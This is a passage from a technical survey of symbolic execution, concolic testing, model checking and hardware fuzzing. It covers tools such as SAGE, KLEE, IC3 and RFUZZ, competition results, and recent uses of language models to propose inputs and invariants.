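Depth-first search is also wasteful when each symbolic run takes a long time, because a run yields at most one new input. *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing* (Godefroid, Levin and Molnar, 2008) describes generational search, the method used in SAGE, a Microsoft tool that tests Windows programs. Generational search negates each condition on the path in turn and solves for a new input each time, so a single symbolic run can produce thousands of inputs. SAGE runs them all and scores each by the number of code blocks it is the first to reach. The input with the highest score gets the next symbolic run. Scoring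 also makes divergences less harmful, because an input that ends up on an old path scores zero and goes to the end of the queue, whereas depth-first search could cycle between two such paths forever.

Generational search doesn't solve guard B either. If it starts from 1,000 zeros, the first generation has 1,000 inputs with a single 1, the second has inputs with two 1s, and the input that triggers the error is in the thousandth generation. Coverage doesn't help guide the search, because every run after the first few executes the same code.

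A strategy aimed at the error line would score each execution by the highest value that `count` reaches, then change the zero that ended the longest run of ones. Starting from 1,000 zeros, it would add a one with each solver call and reach the error after 1,000 calls. Most of the gain comes from the score, because a fuzzer that used the same score and changed one random bit at a time would need about 1,000 tries for each added one. That is about a million tries in all, which would take less than two minutes at 10,000 executions per second.

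No general-purpose score works best on every program. In *Enhancing Dynamic Symbolic Execution by Automatically Learning Search Heuristics*, Cha, Hong and colleagues (2019) compared several strategies. Context-guided search skips a branch if the tool has already tried it after the same sequence of earlier branches. It covered the most branches in `expat`, which reads XML files, but did worse than random choice on the text editor `vim`. Another strategy, which prefers branches close to code that no run has reached, did well on `vim` and poorly on `expat`.

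Their tool, ParaDySE, learns a strategy for each program. It describes branches by a set of common features, gives each feature a weight, and adjusts the weights according to how much code earlier runs covered. In the concolic tests, the learned strategies covered considerably more branches than the hand-written ones on all ten C programs, which ranged from 500 to 150,000 lines. Learning a strategy takes many runs, so it is most useful for a program that developers will test repeatedly.

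### Results on large programs

Early studies used small programs that the researchers had picked, so it was unclear whether the method would work on ordinary software. Cadar, Dunbar and Engler tested this with *KLEE* (2008), which they ran on all 89 programs in GNU Coreutils, the basic Unix commands such as `ls` and `sort`. Few programs have had more testing. KLEE is closer to King's design than to DART's, because it needs no first input and copies the program's state at every branch that can go both ways.

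KLEE spent about an hour on each program. The inputs it generated covered 84.5% of the lines, compared with 67.7% for the tests the developers had written over fifteen years. It kept only the inputs that reached new code, so it needed just 3,321. On 15 programs chosen at random, random inputs covered less than the developers' tests. Comparing coverage somewhat overstates KLEE's advantage, because its tests check only for crashes and failed assertions, while the developers' tests also check that the output is right.

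KLEE also found ten bugs, three of which had been there since at least 1992. One of the three was in `pr`, which prepares text for printing. To expand a tab, `pr` calculates T − (position mod T), where T is the tab width, and writes that many characters into a buffer of size T. But backspaces can make the position negative, and in C the remainder is then negative too. The result can be as large as 2T − 1, so `pr` can write past the end of the buffer. A person reading the code could easily miss this bug, and random text would rarely contain the right mixture of tabs and backspaces.

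SAGE showed that the method could work on much larger programs. *Billions and Billions of Constraints* (Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar, 2013) reports that SAGE was running daily on about 200 machines at Microsoft and had used more than 500 machine-years. It found roughly a third of the bugs that file fuzzing uncovered during the development of Windows 7. Microsoft usually ran SAGE after blackbox fuzzing and automatic code analysis, so those methods had missed the bugs it found. SAGE's developers wrote the report, and the one-third figure covers only bugs in code that reads files. Still, Microsoft's product groups kept using SAGE although they didn't have to.

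Fuzzing first and using the solver only when the fuzzer gets stuck takes less computation. Driller (Stephens and colleagues, 2016) runs the fuzzer AFL until it stops finding new code. A concolic engine then follows the inputs in AFL's queue and solves only for branches that AFL has never taken, and AFL continues from the new inputs. For guard A, AFL reaches the comparison on its first run and the solver supplies 331.

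On 126 programs from a US government contest for automatic hacking systems, symbolic execution alone crashed 16, the fuzzer AFL alone crashed 68, and Driller, which combines the two methods, crashed 77. Most of Driller's crashes therefore came from fuzzing, and the solver added nine programs that fuzzing had not crashed.

### What the method costs

Tracking formulas slows a program down. Bounimova and colleagues describe one symbolic run of a large Office program on a 47-kilobyte file, which executed 1.46 billion instructions in 2,745 seconds, or about 530,000 per second. A processor normally executes billions per second, so the run was several thousand times slower than normal. The path condition had 25,958 entries, and negating them gave 2,980 new inputs. The other 22,978 negations had no solution, because earlier conditions on the path already determined which way the branch went.

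Solving took another 953 seconds, about a quarter of the total. Each new input therefore took about 1.2 seconds, whereas one would have taken 46 minutes with depth-first search.

In five-minute test runs, the solver took up 92% of KLEE's running time until Cadar and colleagues added two shortcuts. KLEE splits a set of conditions into groups that share no unknowns, and gives the solver only the group that matters for the current branch. It also stores old answers and reuses them for related sets. For example, because i < 10 and i = 10 contradict each other, any larger set that contains both has no solution. If a set does have a solution, the same values satisfy any smaller set taken from it. On the same work, the two shortcuts together cut the number of solver calls from 13,717 to 699 and the total time from 300 seconds to 20.

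Copying states takes memory. With a limit of one gigabyte, KLEE's peak number of states averaged 51,385 per program and reached nearly 96,000 for `hostid`, a command that only prints a number identifying the computer. It could hold so many because the copies share any memory they haven't changed. Concolic tools such as DART avoid storing many states by following one path at a time, but they rerun the start of the program for every new input.

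The operating system causes a different problem, because the tool has no formulas for what happens inside it. KLEE includes about 2,500 lines of C that imitate some 40 system calls, including those that open and read files. With these models, KLEE can explore what a program would do with any file contents or with a full disk. Simulating failed calls raised coverage of `pwd` from 21% to 73%. DART makes the real call and uses the result. This takes no extra work, but it tests the program with only the one result the call returned.

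Compiled engines made formula tracking much faster. KLEE interprets a program one instruction at a time, which takes time even for instructions that don't involve the input. Poeplau and Francillon (2020), in *Symbolic execution with SymCC*, moved this work into the compiler. SymCC inserts the code that builds formulas into the program, which then runs directly on the processor and skips the formulas for values that don't depend on the input. It was 12 times faster than KLEE on average, and 10 times faster than QSYM, an engine designed to work with fuzzers. It also found two vulnerabilities in OpenJPEG, an image library that had already been heavily tested. Compiling doesn't make difficult formulas easier to solve or reduce the number of paths, so guards B and C remain as hard as before.

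Choi and colleagues went further and removed the solver. Their tool, Eclipser, changes one byte of the input, runs the program a few times and looks at how the compared values change. On guard A, x = 10, 50 and 90 would give 37, 157 and 277. These lie on a line with slope 3, which gives x = 331. Since 331 doesn't fit into one byte, Eclipser would then try two. On their example program, it took 0.64 seconds, twice as long as KLEE, but it didn't need the source code. It also covered 8.57% more code than KLEE on Coreutils, which suggests that many branches in ordinary programs are simple enough not to need a solver. Hash values don't lie on a line, so this method fails on guard C.

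### Adding language models

Since 2025, researchers have tried language models in several parts of the loop. One use is to repair the solver's output. A program that reads JSON or SQL rejects most inputs early, and a solver that changes one character to satisfy one branch often breaks the syntax of the whole file. In *Cottontail* (Tu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the language model first finds characters that satisfy the path condition, then completes the rest of the input to make it valid. Cottontail also considers the input's structure when choosing a branch, so it spends less time on branches that reach no new code.

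*Hybrid Concolic Testing with Large Language Models for Guided Path Exploration* (2026) proposes using a large language model to choose the paths. This could help with guard B, where a model that correctly interpreted the loop could write the 1,000 ones directly, without any of the 1,000 solver calls.

A more ambitious idea is to have a language model do the reasoning that symbolic execution normally does with formulas, as in *Large Language Model Powered Symbolic Execution* (2025). *Can Large Language Models Simulate Symbolic Execution Output Like KLEE?* (2025) tested how well this works without any symbolic engine. It gave GPT-4o 20 programs that the model had not seen and compared its output with KLEE's. One task was to find the path with the most constraints, which KLEE can identify only by exploring every path. The study concluded that language models were not yet ready to replace symbolic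 execution. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and models have improved so much since then that the result is weak evidence about current ones.

A wrong input from a model does little harm, because running the program on it once exposes the error. But when a solver finds that a path condition has no solution, the tool can rule out that path permanently. A model's prediction that no input exists doesn't justify ruling out the path, however accurate the model is, unless the prediction comes with a proof that a program can check.

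## Model checking

Guard B has too many paths for concolic testing, but its counter takes only 1,001 values. Two runs with the same count respond identically to the same future inputs. Model checking uses this by searching states instead of paths.

### Transition systems and the reachable set

A transition system consists of three formulas that describe a program or chip. I(s) holds if the system can start in state s, T(s, s′) holds if some input takes it from s to s′ in one step, and Bad(s) holds if s is an error state. For guard B, where a step is one pass through the loop, I is "count = 0", T is "count′ = count + 1 or count′ = 0", and Bad is "count = 1000".

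Let Rᵢ be the set of states reachable within i steps. The algorithm for finite systems described earlier computes these sets in turn:

R₀ = all states that satisfy I

Rᵢ₊₁ = Rᵢ, plus every s′ for which T(s, s′) holds for some s in Rᵢ

The search stops when Rᵢ₊₁ = Rᵢ, meaning another step adds no states. The set Rᵢ is then a fixed point and contains every reachable state.

The oldest kind of model checker uses explicit search, which stores the reachable states one by one in a table. On guard B, it stores 1,001 states and follows about 2,000 transitions, which takes a fraction of a second. If it also records how it first reached each state, it can trace the route back from state 1,000 and output the shortest counterexample, 1,000 ones in a row.

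Explicit search soon runs into state explosion. A chip with 200 one-bit registers has 2²⁰⁰ possible states, and listing them at a billion per second would take about 5 × 10⁴³ years. Even a very simple chip, in which each register just stores the signal from its own input pin, can reach any of these states in one step. Most later methods avoid listing states individually.

### Decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram stores a set of states as a flow chart that tests one bit at a time and ends in "in the set" or "not in the set". Identical parts are stored only once. For example, the set of 200-bit states with an even number of ones has 2¹⁹⁹ members, but its diagram needs only 399 tests, because all that matters about the earlier bits is whether they contain an even or odd number of ones. A model checker can compute the diagram for Rᵢ₊₁ directly from the diagrams for Rᵢ and T.

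The size of a diagram depends heavily on the order of the tests. To check whether two 100-bit registers are equal, a diagram that alternates between their bits needs 300 tests, while one that tests every bit of the first register before the second needs more than 2¹⁰⁰. For multiplication, every order gives a diagram that grows exponentially with the number of bits. Arithmetic circuits were therefore a persistent problem for this method, and most hardware model checkers now use SAT solvers instead.

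### Bounded model checking

Bounded model checking asks a solver for a run of at most k steps that reaches an error:

I(s₀) and T(s₀, s₁) and … and T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) and (Bad(s₀) or … or Bad(sₖ))

Bounded model checking solves a formula whose unknowns are the states s₀ to sₖ and the inputs between them. Any solution is a counterexample, a run that reaches an error within k steps. If there is no solution, no run of up to k steps reaches an error, but a longer run still might.

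For guard B, the formula first has a solution at k = 1,000. At that bound it contains 1,001 copies of the ten-bit register and 1,000 input bits, or about 11,000 unknowns. Solvers often handle much larger formulas, but a tester doesn't usually know the required bound in advance. A tool that raises k one step at a time has to rule out the 1,000 bounds from 0 to 999 first, and a tool with a fixed bound of 30 would miss the error.

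The 200-pin chip is the opposite case. If its error state is all registers holding 1, the solver finds the input at k = 1, while explicit search might have to list 2²⁰⁰ states. Bounded model checking works best when the error is a few steps from the start, however many states there are, while explicit search can go much deeper if there are few states.

### Proving that an error is unreachable

A small change to guard B makes its error unreachable:

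```c
// Safe counter: like guard B, but restarts at 500.
count = 0;
for (;;) {
    if (count == 500) count = 0;
    else if (next_bit() == 1) count = count + 1;
    else count = 0;
    if (count == 1000) reach_error();
}
```

Bounded model checking finds no error here for any k, but this alone never settles the matter. An invariant does. An invariant is a condition that holds in every reachable state. To prove safety with a condition J, it is enough to check three things:

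1. Every starting state satisfies J.
2. If s satisfies J and T(s, s′) holds, then s′ satisfies J.
3. No state that satisfies J is bad.

A condition that passes the first two checks is an inductive invariant. The condition "count ≠ 1000" is true in every reachable state, but it fails the second check because a count of 999 satisfies it and leads to 1000. The state 999 is called a counterexample to induction. It isn't a real error, since the program can never reach it, but the condition is too weak to rule it out.

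The condition "count ≤ 500" passes all three checks. The counter starts at 0. From a value below 500 it either goes to 0 or rises by one, and from 500 it goes to 0, so it never exceeds 500. No value up to 500 equals 1,000. The search can stop here, because the first state satisfies the condition and every step preserves it, so it holds in every state of every run, however long. If the counter restarted at 2⁶⁰ and the error were at 2⁶², explicit search would have to visit about 10¹⁸ states, while the proof would still need only three short checks.

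The hard part is finding the invariant. A safe system always has one, since the exact set of reachable states passes all three checks, but that set may be too complicated to write down.

### k-induction

A tool that uses k-induction sometimes doesn't need a new invariant. It shows that k good states in a row always lead to another good state, rather than showing this for a single good state. It also uses bounded model checking to confirm that the first k states of every run are good.

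On the safe counter, this works with the original condition "count ≠ 1000" once k reaches 500. The longest chain of good states leading to the error is 501, 502, …, 999, which has 499 states. It can't start any earlier because 500 leads to 0, not 501. So no chain of 500 good states leads to the error.

A small change to the system can break this method, though. Suppose the counter also had a pause input that leaves the count unchanged. Then a chain could repeat 999 any number of times before reaching 1,000, so no value of k would work. Tools avoid this by requiring all the states in a chain to be different, but k may still have to be very large.

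### IC3

IC3, also called PDR (property-directed reachability), builds an invariant piece by piece. It keeps a sequence of formulas F₀, F₁, …, Fₖ, called frames. Each Fᵢ holds in every state reachable within i steps, and usually in some unreachable states as well. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Find a state in the last frame that is bad or can lead to a bad state. On the safe counter, this could be 999.
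2. Ask the solver whether any state in the previous frame leads there. If one does, repeat the question for that state. If the chain goes back to a starting state, it is a real counterexample.
3. If none does, add a condition that excludes the state. First drop as many details from the condition as possible, so that it excludes other unreachable states too.
4. Copy each condition to the next frame if it still holds one step later. If two neighbouring frames become equal, they are an inductive invariant and the proof is finished. Otherwise, add a frame when the last one has no such states left.

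Step 3 makes the method practical. In binary, 999 is 1111100111. Excluding only this number would make little progress, but the condition "the first bit is 0" excludes all 512 values from 512 upward. The value 511 meets this condition but leads to 512, which doesn't, so IC3 then has to exclude 511 too. Four conditions of this kind are enough to express "count ≤ 500".

Some simple invariants become very long when IC3 expresses them as conditions on individual bits. *CIll* (Su, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small circuit that adds the inputs a, b and c in two different orders. Four registers hold r₁ = a + b, r₂ = c, r₃ = a + c and r₄ = b. The next cycle computes r₁ + r₂ and r₃ + r₄, and proving that the results are equal requires the invariant r₁ + r₂ = r₃ + r₄. A person can write this in one line of algebra, but each bit of a sum depends on carries from all the lower bits,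 so the number of conditions IC3 needs grows exponentially with the width of the registers.

### Abstraction and refinement

Another way to handle a huge system is to leave out most of its details. An abstraction tracks only a few facts about each state and allows any step consistent with them. It over-approximates the system, so if the abstraction is safe, the system is too. If the abstraction contains a route to the error, a solver checks whether the real system can follow it. If it can't, the tool finds the missing fact that allowed the false route, adds it to the abstraction and tries again. This loop is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement.

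For the safe counter, a first abstraction might record only whether the count is 1,000. It would allow a jump from any other value to the error. The solver shows that the real program can't jump from 0 to 1,000, and the tool might respond by adding the fact "count ≤ 500". In the new abstraction, states where this fact holds lead only to states where it still holds, which proves safety.

The loop depends on the tool choosing useful facts. Adding "count = 999" would exclude one false route but leave another through 998, and the tool could continue like this for hundreds of rounds. On guard B, where the error is real, a similar process could take about a thousand rounds before the abstract route matched the true one.

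### Guards A and C

Guard A doesn't require a search over many steps. Bounded model checking gives the solver the same equation as concolic testing did. Explicit search might have to try all 2³² inputs from a single state, which would take about four seconds at a billion tries per second. The same search would be impractical for a 64-bit input.

All of these methods fail on guard C, most likely by timing out. Bounded model checking and IC3 both need a solver to invert the hash, as concolic testing did. A decision diagram of the hash would be too large to build. An invariant can't prove the error unreachable, since some inputs almost certainly trigger it.

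### What the possible outcomes mean

| Outcome | What it establishes | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample | The error is reachable | Run the system on the inputs |
| Proof | No input of any length reaches the error | Test the invariant on starting states, single steps and bad states |
| Proof up to k | No run of at most k steps reaches the error | Check the solver's proof that the formula has no solution |
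| Timeout or out of memory | Nothing about whether the error is reachable | Not applicable |

A proof applies to the transition system, so it carries over to the program or circuit only if the translation is accurate. Developers can overlook the limit of the third outcome, because a bounded check that finds nothing may report only success. With a bound of 999, the check gives the same result for guard B and the safe counter.

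Hardware model checkers increasingly have to supply evidence whether they find a design faulty or safe. In the hardware competition, a tool that finds an error supplies a sequence of inputs, and one that finds the design safe supplies a "witness circuit" that encodes the proof (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, 2025). A separate program then checks the evidence, which takes only a fraction of the total time.

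### How much current tools can solve

Two competitions measure what automatic tools can do. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes the 2026 software competition, SV-COMP, which had 36,402 tasks for C programs and 1,731 for Java. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per task. Many entrants combine several of the methods above, and some are not strictly model checkers. *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) describes the latest hardware competition, which allowed one hour per task on 16 processor cores with 120 gigabytes of memory.

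| Track | Tasks | Winner | Solved by winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software: reachability in C | 14,375 | CPAchecker | 8,053 (56%) |
| Software: code from larger systems | 4,394 | Mopsa | 1,920 (44%) |
| Hardware: circuits as single bits | 330 | rIC3 | 274 (83%) |
| Hardware: circuits with machine words | 330 | rIC3 | 267 (81%) |
| Hardware: machine words and arrays | 310 | Pono | 165 (53%) |

The competitions chose their tasks differently, so these shares don't show that hardware is easier than software. The hardware organisers removed more than 5,400 tasks that all the tools could solve within ten seconds, and limited how many came from any one family of designs. The tools left 171 of the 640 word-level tasks unsolved. At the bit level, which also included 264 liveness tasks, they left 86 of 594 unsolved.

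The software rankings depend on more than the number of tasks solved. UAutomizer won the overall C ranking with 16,550 solved tasks, although CPAchecker solved 21,632. A correct proof earns two points and a correct counterexample one, and the overall score gives small categories the same weight as large ones. Many categories also require a separate tool to confirm the evidence. In the main reachability category, ESBMC-kind gave 9,729 correct answers to CPAchecker's 8,418, but it came second because 2,456 of its answers lacked confirmation. The table also leaves out entries without an active team. One of these, VeriAbsL, scored higher in the main reachability category than the official winner.

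The best tools rarely gave wrong answers. The three overall medallists in C solved 54,340 tasks between them, with 13 false alarms and six wrong proofs. SV-COMP deducts 16 points for a false alarm and 32 for a wrong proof, so teams have good reason to let a tool give up rather than risk a wrong answer. Other entries were less reliable. For example, iekke, the third-placed tool for concurrent programs, gave 66 wrong answers and 2,473 correct ones.

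At the bit level of the hardware competition, 23 of 833 counterexamples and nine of 992 proof certificates failed their checks. An answer with an invalid certificate may still be right, but the competition gave it no credit. Checking all the certificates took 33 hours, compared with 900 hours for solving the tasks.

### Neural networks as proof certificates

Checking a proof takes much less computation than finding one, so the proof can come from an unreliable source. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) uses small neural networks this way to prove liveness properties, such as "the counter always returns to 0".

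A proof of this kind can use a ranking function, whose value keeps falling until the desired event happens. For the safe counter, one such function is V = 501 − count. Whenever the count is above 0, the next step either resets it to 0 or lowers V by one. Since V is at least 1 in every reachable state, it can't fall forever, so the counter must return to 0.

For more complicated designs, the method learns V:

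1. Combine the design with a small automaton that passes through marked states infinitely often exactly when a run violates the property.
2. Simulate random runs and record pairs of neighbouring states.
3. Train a network V so that it never rises from one state to the next, and falls by at least ε after every marked state. The error for each pair is max(0, V(next) − V(current) + ε·m), where m is 1 if the current state is marked and 0 otherwise.
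4. When the total error is exactly zero, convert the network to integer arithmetic and ask a solver for any step of the design that breaks the rules.
5. If the solver finds one, add it to the training data and return to step 3. If there is none, the property is proved.

The solver's check covers every possible step, so the proof doesn't depend on how well the training data represent the design. Training uses gradients to adjust the network's weights, not to search for inputs to the chip. The method can't find counterexamples. If the property is false, training can't succeed because no valid ranking function exists.

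On 194 tasks, the method solved on average 60% more than the academic tool ABC, 34% more than nuXmv and 11% more than the leading commercial tool, for any time budget under five hours. These tasks concerned liveness, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would prove an error line unreachable. *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to safety properties by having the network also represent an inductive invariant.

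### Invariants proposed by language models

Language models can propose invariants in ordinary notation, such as r₁ + r₂ = r₃ + r₄. These invariants must pass the same three checks, so a wrong suggestion wastes time but can't lead to a false proof.

Su and colleagues use ChatGPT-5.2 in a loop to help prove properties of circuits. The model receives the circuit's source code and a counterexample to induction, then proposes extra conditions to rule out the counterexample. Bounded model checking looks for quick refutations, and IC3 and k-induction try to complete the proof. If they fail, the model receives the new counterexample. It is not allowed to edit the design or add assumptions, since either could make the property true without proving it for the original circuit.

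They tested the loop on 222 checks of three small processors. Conventional tools solved 146 within five hours each. The loop proved 43 of the other 76 in between 14 minutes and six hours each, with one proof exceeding the time limit. The language model took up most of that time. The checks replaced multiplication and division with simpler operations, and the loop failed when the team restored the real arithmetic.

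All 33 remaining failures were on SERV, a processor that handles numbers one bit at a time. The shortest run that refutes a wrong suggestion on SERV can take nearly 100 cycles. The bounded check often missed such runs, so the model got no feedback on which of its suggestions were wrong. Guard B causes the same problem in a more extreme form.

In *Large Lemma Miners*, Peled, Kroening and colleagues (2025) tested six language models on 109 hardware tasks. With up to seven rounds of feedback, at least one model found a valid proof for 98 of them. The method solved 27 of the 31 tasks the team called challenging, meaning that at least one of three conventional tools failed to prove them within ten minutes. However, another of those tools often needed only seconds. Only one of the 31 remained unproved after an hour with each of the three tools, and the language models solved it in 29 seconds. This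 makes them a useful addition to the conventional tools, but the results don't suggest that they could replace them.

Distributed protocols, the rules by which several computers coordinate, are harder to verify because the proof must hold for any number of computers. *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a tool that follows IC3's procedure but has a language model write the conditions that exclude unwanted states. The tool found invariants for all 29 benchmark protocols, including several that none of the compared tools could solve, and a proof system confirmed each invariant for systems of any size. Experts often need weeks or months to find such invariants by hand.

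A good suggested invariant can make software verification much faster. *Not All Invariants Are Equal* (2026) describes a division program in which the variable b always equals a times y. The conventional verifier UAutomizer produced an invariant with 18 alternatives, which listed separate cases such as the one where a = 16 and b = 16y. When a small language model proposed a·y = b, the verification time fell from 214 seconds to 5.4, including the model's running time.

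A single example doesn't show how often this happens, and the choice of conventional tool matters a lot. *Quokka* (2025) reports that UAutomizer, which uses no language model, solved more tasks than two verifiers based on language models, even on datasets chosen by those verifiers' developers. A third such verifier, LEMUR, did better. It solved 12 of 50 randomly chosen tasks that UAutomizer could not solve within the same ten-minute limit.

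## Reaching rare states in hardware designs

As a circuit, guard B has one input pin, one small register and an error that takes 1,000 clock cycles to reach. A real chip has thousands of registers that affect each other. Engineers describe it at the register-transfer level (RTL), as registers and the logic that updates them each clock cycle. All the blocks of an RTL description run in every cycle, whereas a simple program runs one statement at a time. Some bugs therefore appear only when events in different blocks coincide, often after a long sequence of inputs.

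Computers simulate all this parallel activity slowly. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues report in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* that a full-chip simulation runs at 2 to 3 cycles per second. The chip ran at 2.66 billion cycles per second, so a single simulation would need about 30 years to cover one second of its operation. All the simulation a large server farm does before manufacture covers no more than a few minutes of the finished processor's operation.

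Software developers can send out a patch, but correcting a circuit usually means manufacturing the chip again, which happens often. According to Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported success with the first manufactured version, compared with 14.4% in 2024. Logic errors are a major cause, but firmware, power and timing problems also contribute. Siemens EDA also found that verification takes up about half of project time.

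### Constrained random simulation

The industry's usual method is constrained random simulation. Engineers write a generator that produces random inputs within rules, such as "only valid instructions", and favours awkward cases. They run the design on these inputs and compare its behaviour with a reference model. They also list the situations they want to see and keep running tests until each has occurred. Kaivola and colleagues explain that engineers hope inputs random enough to hit everything on the list will also hit most of the situations nobody thought to list.

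Guard B takes about 2¹⁰⁰¹ cycles to satisfy on average if each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but only about 1,720 if the generator is biased to produce a 1 with probability 0.999. To choose that bias, an engineer has to suspect that long runs of ones matter. Restricting x to values below 1,000 makes guard A easy to satisfy, but the error becomes impossible to find if x is restricted to values above 1,000.

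Coverage rises quickly at first and then stalls because the situations that remain are the rarest ones. Extra machines find few new bugs in fuzzing for the same reason. According to Kaivola and colleagues, coverage stalls well below 100% for most coverage goals. Ahmed, Farahmandi and Mishra write in *Directed Test Generation using Concolic Testing on RTL models* that even billions of random tests leave some corner cases uncovered. Engineers traditionally write tests for these cases by hand.

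### Concolic testing of a circuit

Lyu and Mishra automate this last step in *Scalable Concolic Testing of RTL Models*. Their example circuit reads an eight-bit input each cycle and has two registers, a and b, which start at 128 and 138. One input value raises a by 1, another lowers it by 1, and two more do the same for b. The other 252 values change neither register. The target branch runs only if a > b, so reaching it takes 11 more steps that raise a or lower b than steps that do the opposite. Random inputs rarely change either register, and half of the changes are in the wrong direction.

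Their tool works as follows:

1. Simulate the design on random inputs for a fixed number of cycles, and record which blocks of code ran in each cycle.
2. For each block that changes a or b, ask a solver whether any state exists in which a > b is false before the block runs and true afterwards. The blocks that raise a or lower b pass this test. The other two fail, and so does the block that resets both registers.
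3. Link the blocks that pass to the target, then search for blocks that lead to them in the same way. A block's distance is the number of links between it and the target.
4. Among the branches that the run could have taken instead, choose one with the smallest distance, preferring early cycles.
5. Unroll the design up to that cycle by giving each register a separate variable for every new value, such as a₀, a₁ and a₂. Solve the resulting constraints for the inputs.
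6. Simulate the new inputs, fix the part of the run up to the chosen cycle, and return to step 4. If the search gets to the last cycle without reaching the target, increase the distance of the blocks it used and start again from the first cycle.

The tool reached the target in 11 rounds. An earlier version of the method linked the target to every block after which a > b could be true. This included the block that lowers a, since a might already be far above b. The earlier version chose helpful and unhelpful blocks about equally often and never reached the target.

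On guard B, the test in step 2 would select `count = count + 1`, because this statement can turn 999 into 1,000. The search would then replace zeros with ones, starting from the first cycle, and reach the error in at most 1,000 solver calls. But the tester would first have to set the simulation length to at least 1,000 cycles, which is similar to choosing the bound in bounded model checking.

### Triggering hidden malicious circuits

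A hardware Trojan is a malicious circuit hidden in a design, for example in a component from an outside supplier. It might leak an encryption key or shut down the chip, but only after a rare trigger. In *Scalable Hardware Trojan Activation by Interleaving Concrete Simulation and Symbolic Execution*, Ahmed, Farahmandi and colleagues simulate a design for a million random cycles. Because triggers are rare, they treat every branch that never ran as suspicious and use concolic testing to generate an input that runs each one. An engineer still has to judge whether the circuit behind the branch is malicious.

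One of their test designs, AES-T1000, is an encryption circuit whose Trojan activates only on one 128-bit value. A random input has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of matching it, but the solver can get the value directly from the comparison, as it does for guard A.

The team compared their tool with EBMC, a bounded model checker, on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Some of the designs they tested came from a public collection of Trojans, and the team built the larger ones by chaining more rounds of encryption.

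| Design | Lines of code | EBMC | Concolic testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus switch (wb_conmax-T200) | 63,000 | 9 s, 0.7 GB | 13 s, 0.1 GB |
| AES-T1000 | 456,000 | 68 s, 7.4 GB | 4 s, 0.5 GB |
| AES, 20 rounds | 668,000 | 110 s, 13.2 GB | 86 s, 1.1 GB |
| AES, 25 rounds | 886,000 | Out of memory | 151 s, 1.4 GB |
| AES, 40 rounds | 1,693,000 | Out of memory | 851 s, 2.5 GB |

In the chained designs, the trigger depends on the output of the last round, so the solver has to account for every round before it. This is probably feasible because anyone with the key can reverse the encryption, and the tester controls the circuit's inputs. Guard C's hash can't be reversed this way, so the result doesn't apply to it.

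Concolic testing uses less memory than bounded model checking because its formula covers only the branches that one run took. A bounded model checker's formula repeats the logic of the whole design, including every branch, for every cycle. On a ten-round design, increasing the length of the run from 15 to 40 cycles raised the memory use of EBMC, a bounded model checker, to more than 10 gigabytes, while concolic testing's memory use hardly changed.

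EBMC failed on the largest designs partly because the computer was small. Lyu and Mishra ran similar designs on a server, where EBMC finished the 40-round version using 34 gigabytes, while their tool used 3. They also tried to reach the 20 rarest branches in each of several other designs. On the seven designs that both tools completed, EBMC took 2,669 seconds in total and concolic testing took 193.

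On `usb_phy`, a USB circuit of about 1,000 lines, however, concolic testing was slower than EBMC, taking 134 seconds compared with 3. Paul Cunningham, who runs verification at the chip-design software company Cadence, praised the method on SemiWiki but noted that the paper doesn't explain this exception. He also said that Cadence was developing its own concolic engine. None of these experiments included the model checkers that now win competitions, so the size of concolic testing's advantage over current tools is unclear.

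### What following one path gives up

A bounded model checker can prove that no run up to its bound reaches the target. If concolic testing stops after trying many paths without reaching the target, an untried path may still reach it. Ahmed and colleagues' tool missed one of six suspicious branches in a design called AES-T2000. The missed branch was probably the one that, according to Lyu and Mishra, runs only after 2¹²⁷ cycles, which is too many to simulate.

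The search can also fail on targets that are only a few cycles away. *Sequence-Based Incremental Concolic Testing of RTL Models* (Witharana, Jayasena and Mishra, 2023) gives the example of a branch that runs when a memory returns a particular value from a particular address. An earlier cycle must have written that value there, but writing requires the write signal to be on and the read signal off, the opposite of what reading requires. Branches that lead to a write therefore appear to lead away from the target.

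The tool handles this by tracing the value backwards through the code. The output comes from the memory, and the memory's content comes from the write input. This splits the search into two easier targets, writing the value to the address and then reading it. The tool solves for inputs that perform the write, keeps them, and continues from there to the read.

They tested this on eight situations in a cache design of about 10,000 lines. EBMC reached one, the earlier concolic method reached three, and the new method reached all eight, each in under 90 seconds. The team chose the eight situations, and several were the kind the method was designed for. But the earlier method's failures show how much concolic testing depends on choosing the right branch. *Logic Solver Guided Directed Fuzzing for Hardware Designs* (2025) still lists the exponential growth in paths as an obstacle to using concolic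 testing on RTL.

### Fuzzing a processor

Hardware fuzzers adapt AFL's loop to circuits. *SoK* (Murali, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) surveys these tools, which differ most in how they define new behaviour. RFUZZ (2018) feeds a design raw bits and monitors its multiplexers, each of which passes on one of several signals depending on a control signal. An `if` in RTL usually becomes a multiplexer. RFUZZ keeps an input if it switches a control signal that no earlier input switched. To save time, it can run the design on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can configure to behave like another circuit.

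DifuzzRTL (2021) instead tracks the registers that determine those control signals and counts each new combination of their values. For guard B, RFUZZ's measure rates an input with 900 ones in a row no higher than one with ten, whereas DifuzzRTL treats each new value of `count` as progress, so the fuzzer can build up the 1,000 ones gradually. However, a counter unrelated to any bug also keeps producing new values, which can fill the queue with useless inputs.

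TheHuzz (2022) combines several coverage measures, including which branches ran and which bits changed. In *What the Fuzz! Pushing Beyond Randomness in Hardware Security with Generative AI*, Singh, Rostami and colleagues (2026) point out that such measures ignore the order of events. In their example, a bus circuit completes a transfer only if an acknowledgement arrives after a request. Ordinary coverage also counts an acknowledgement that arrives before the request, even though it has no effect.

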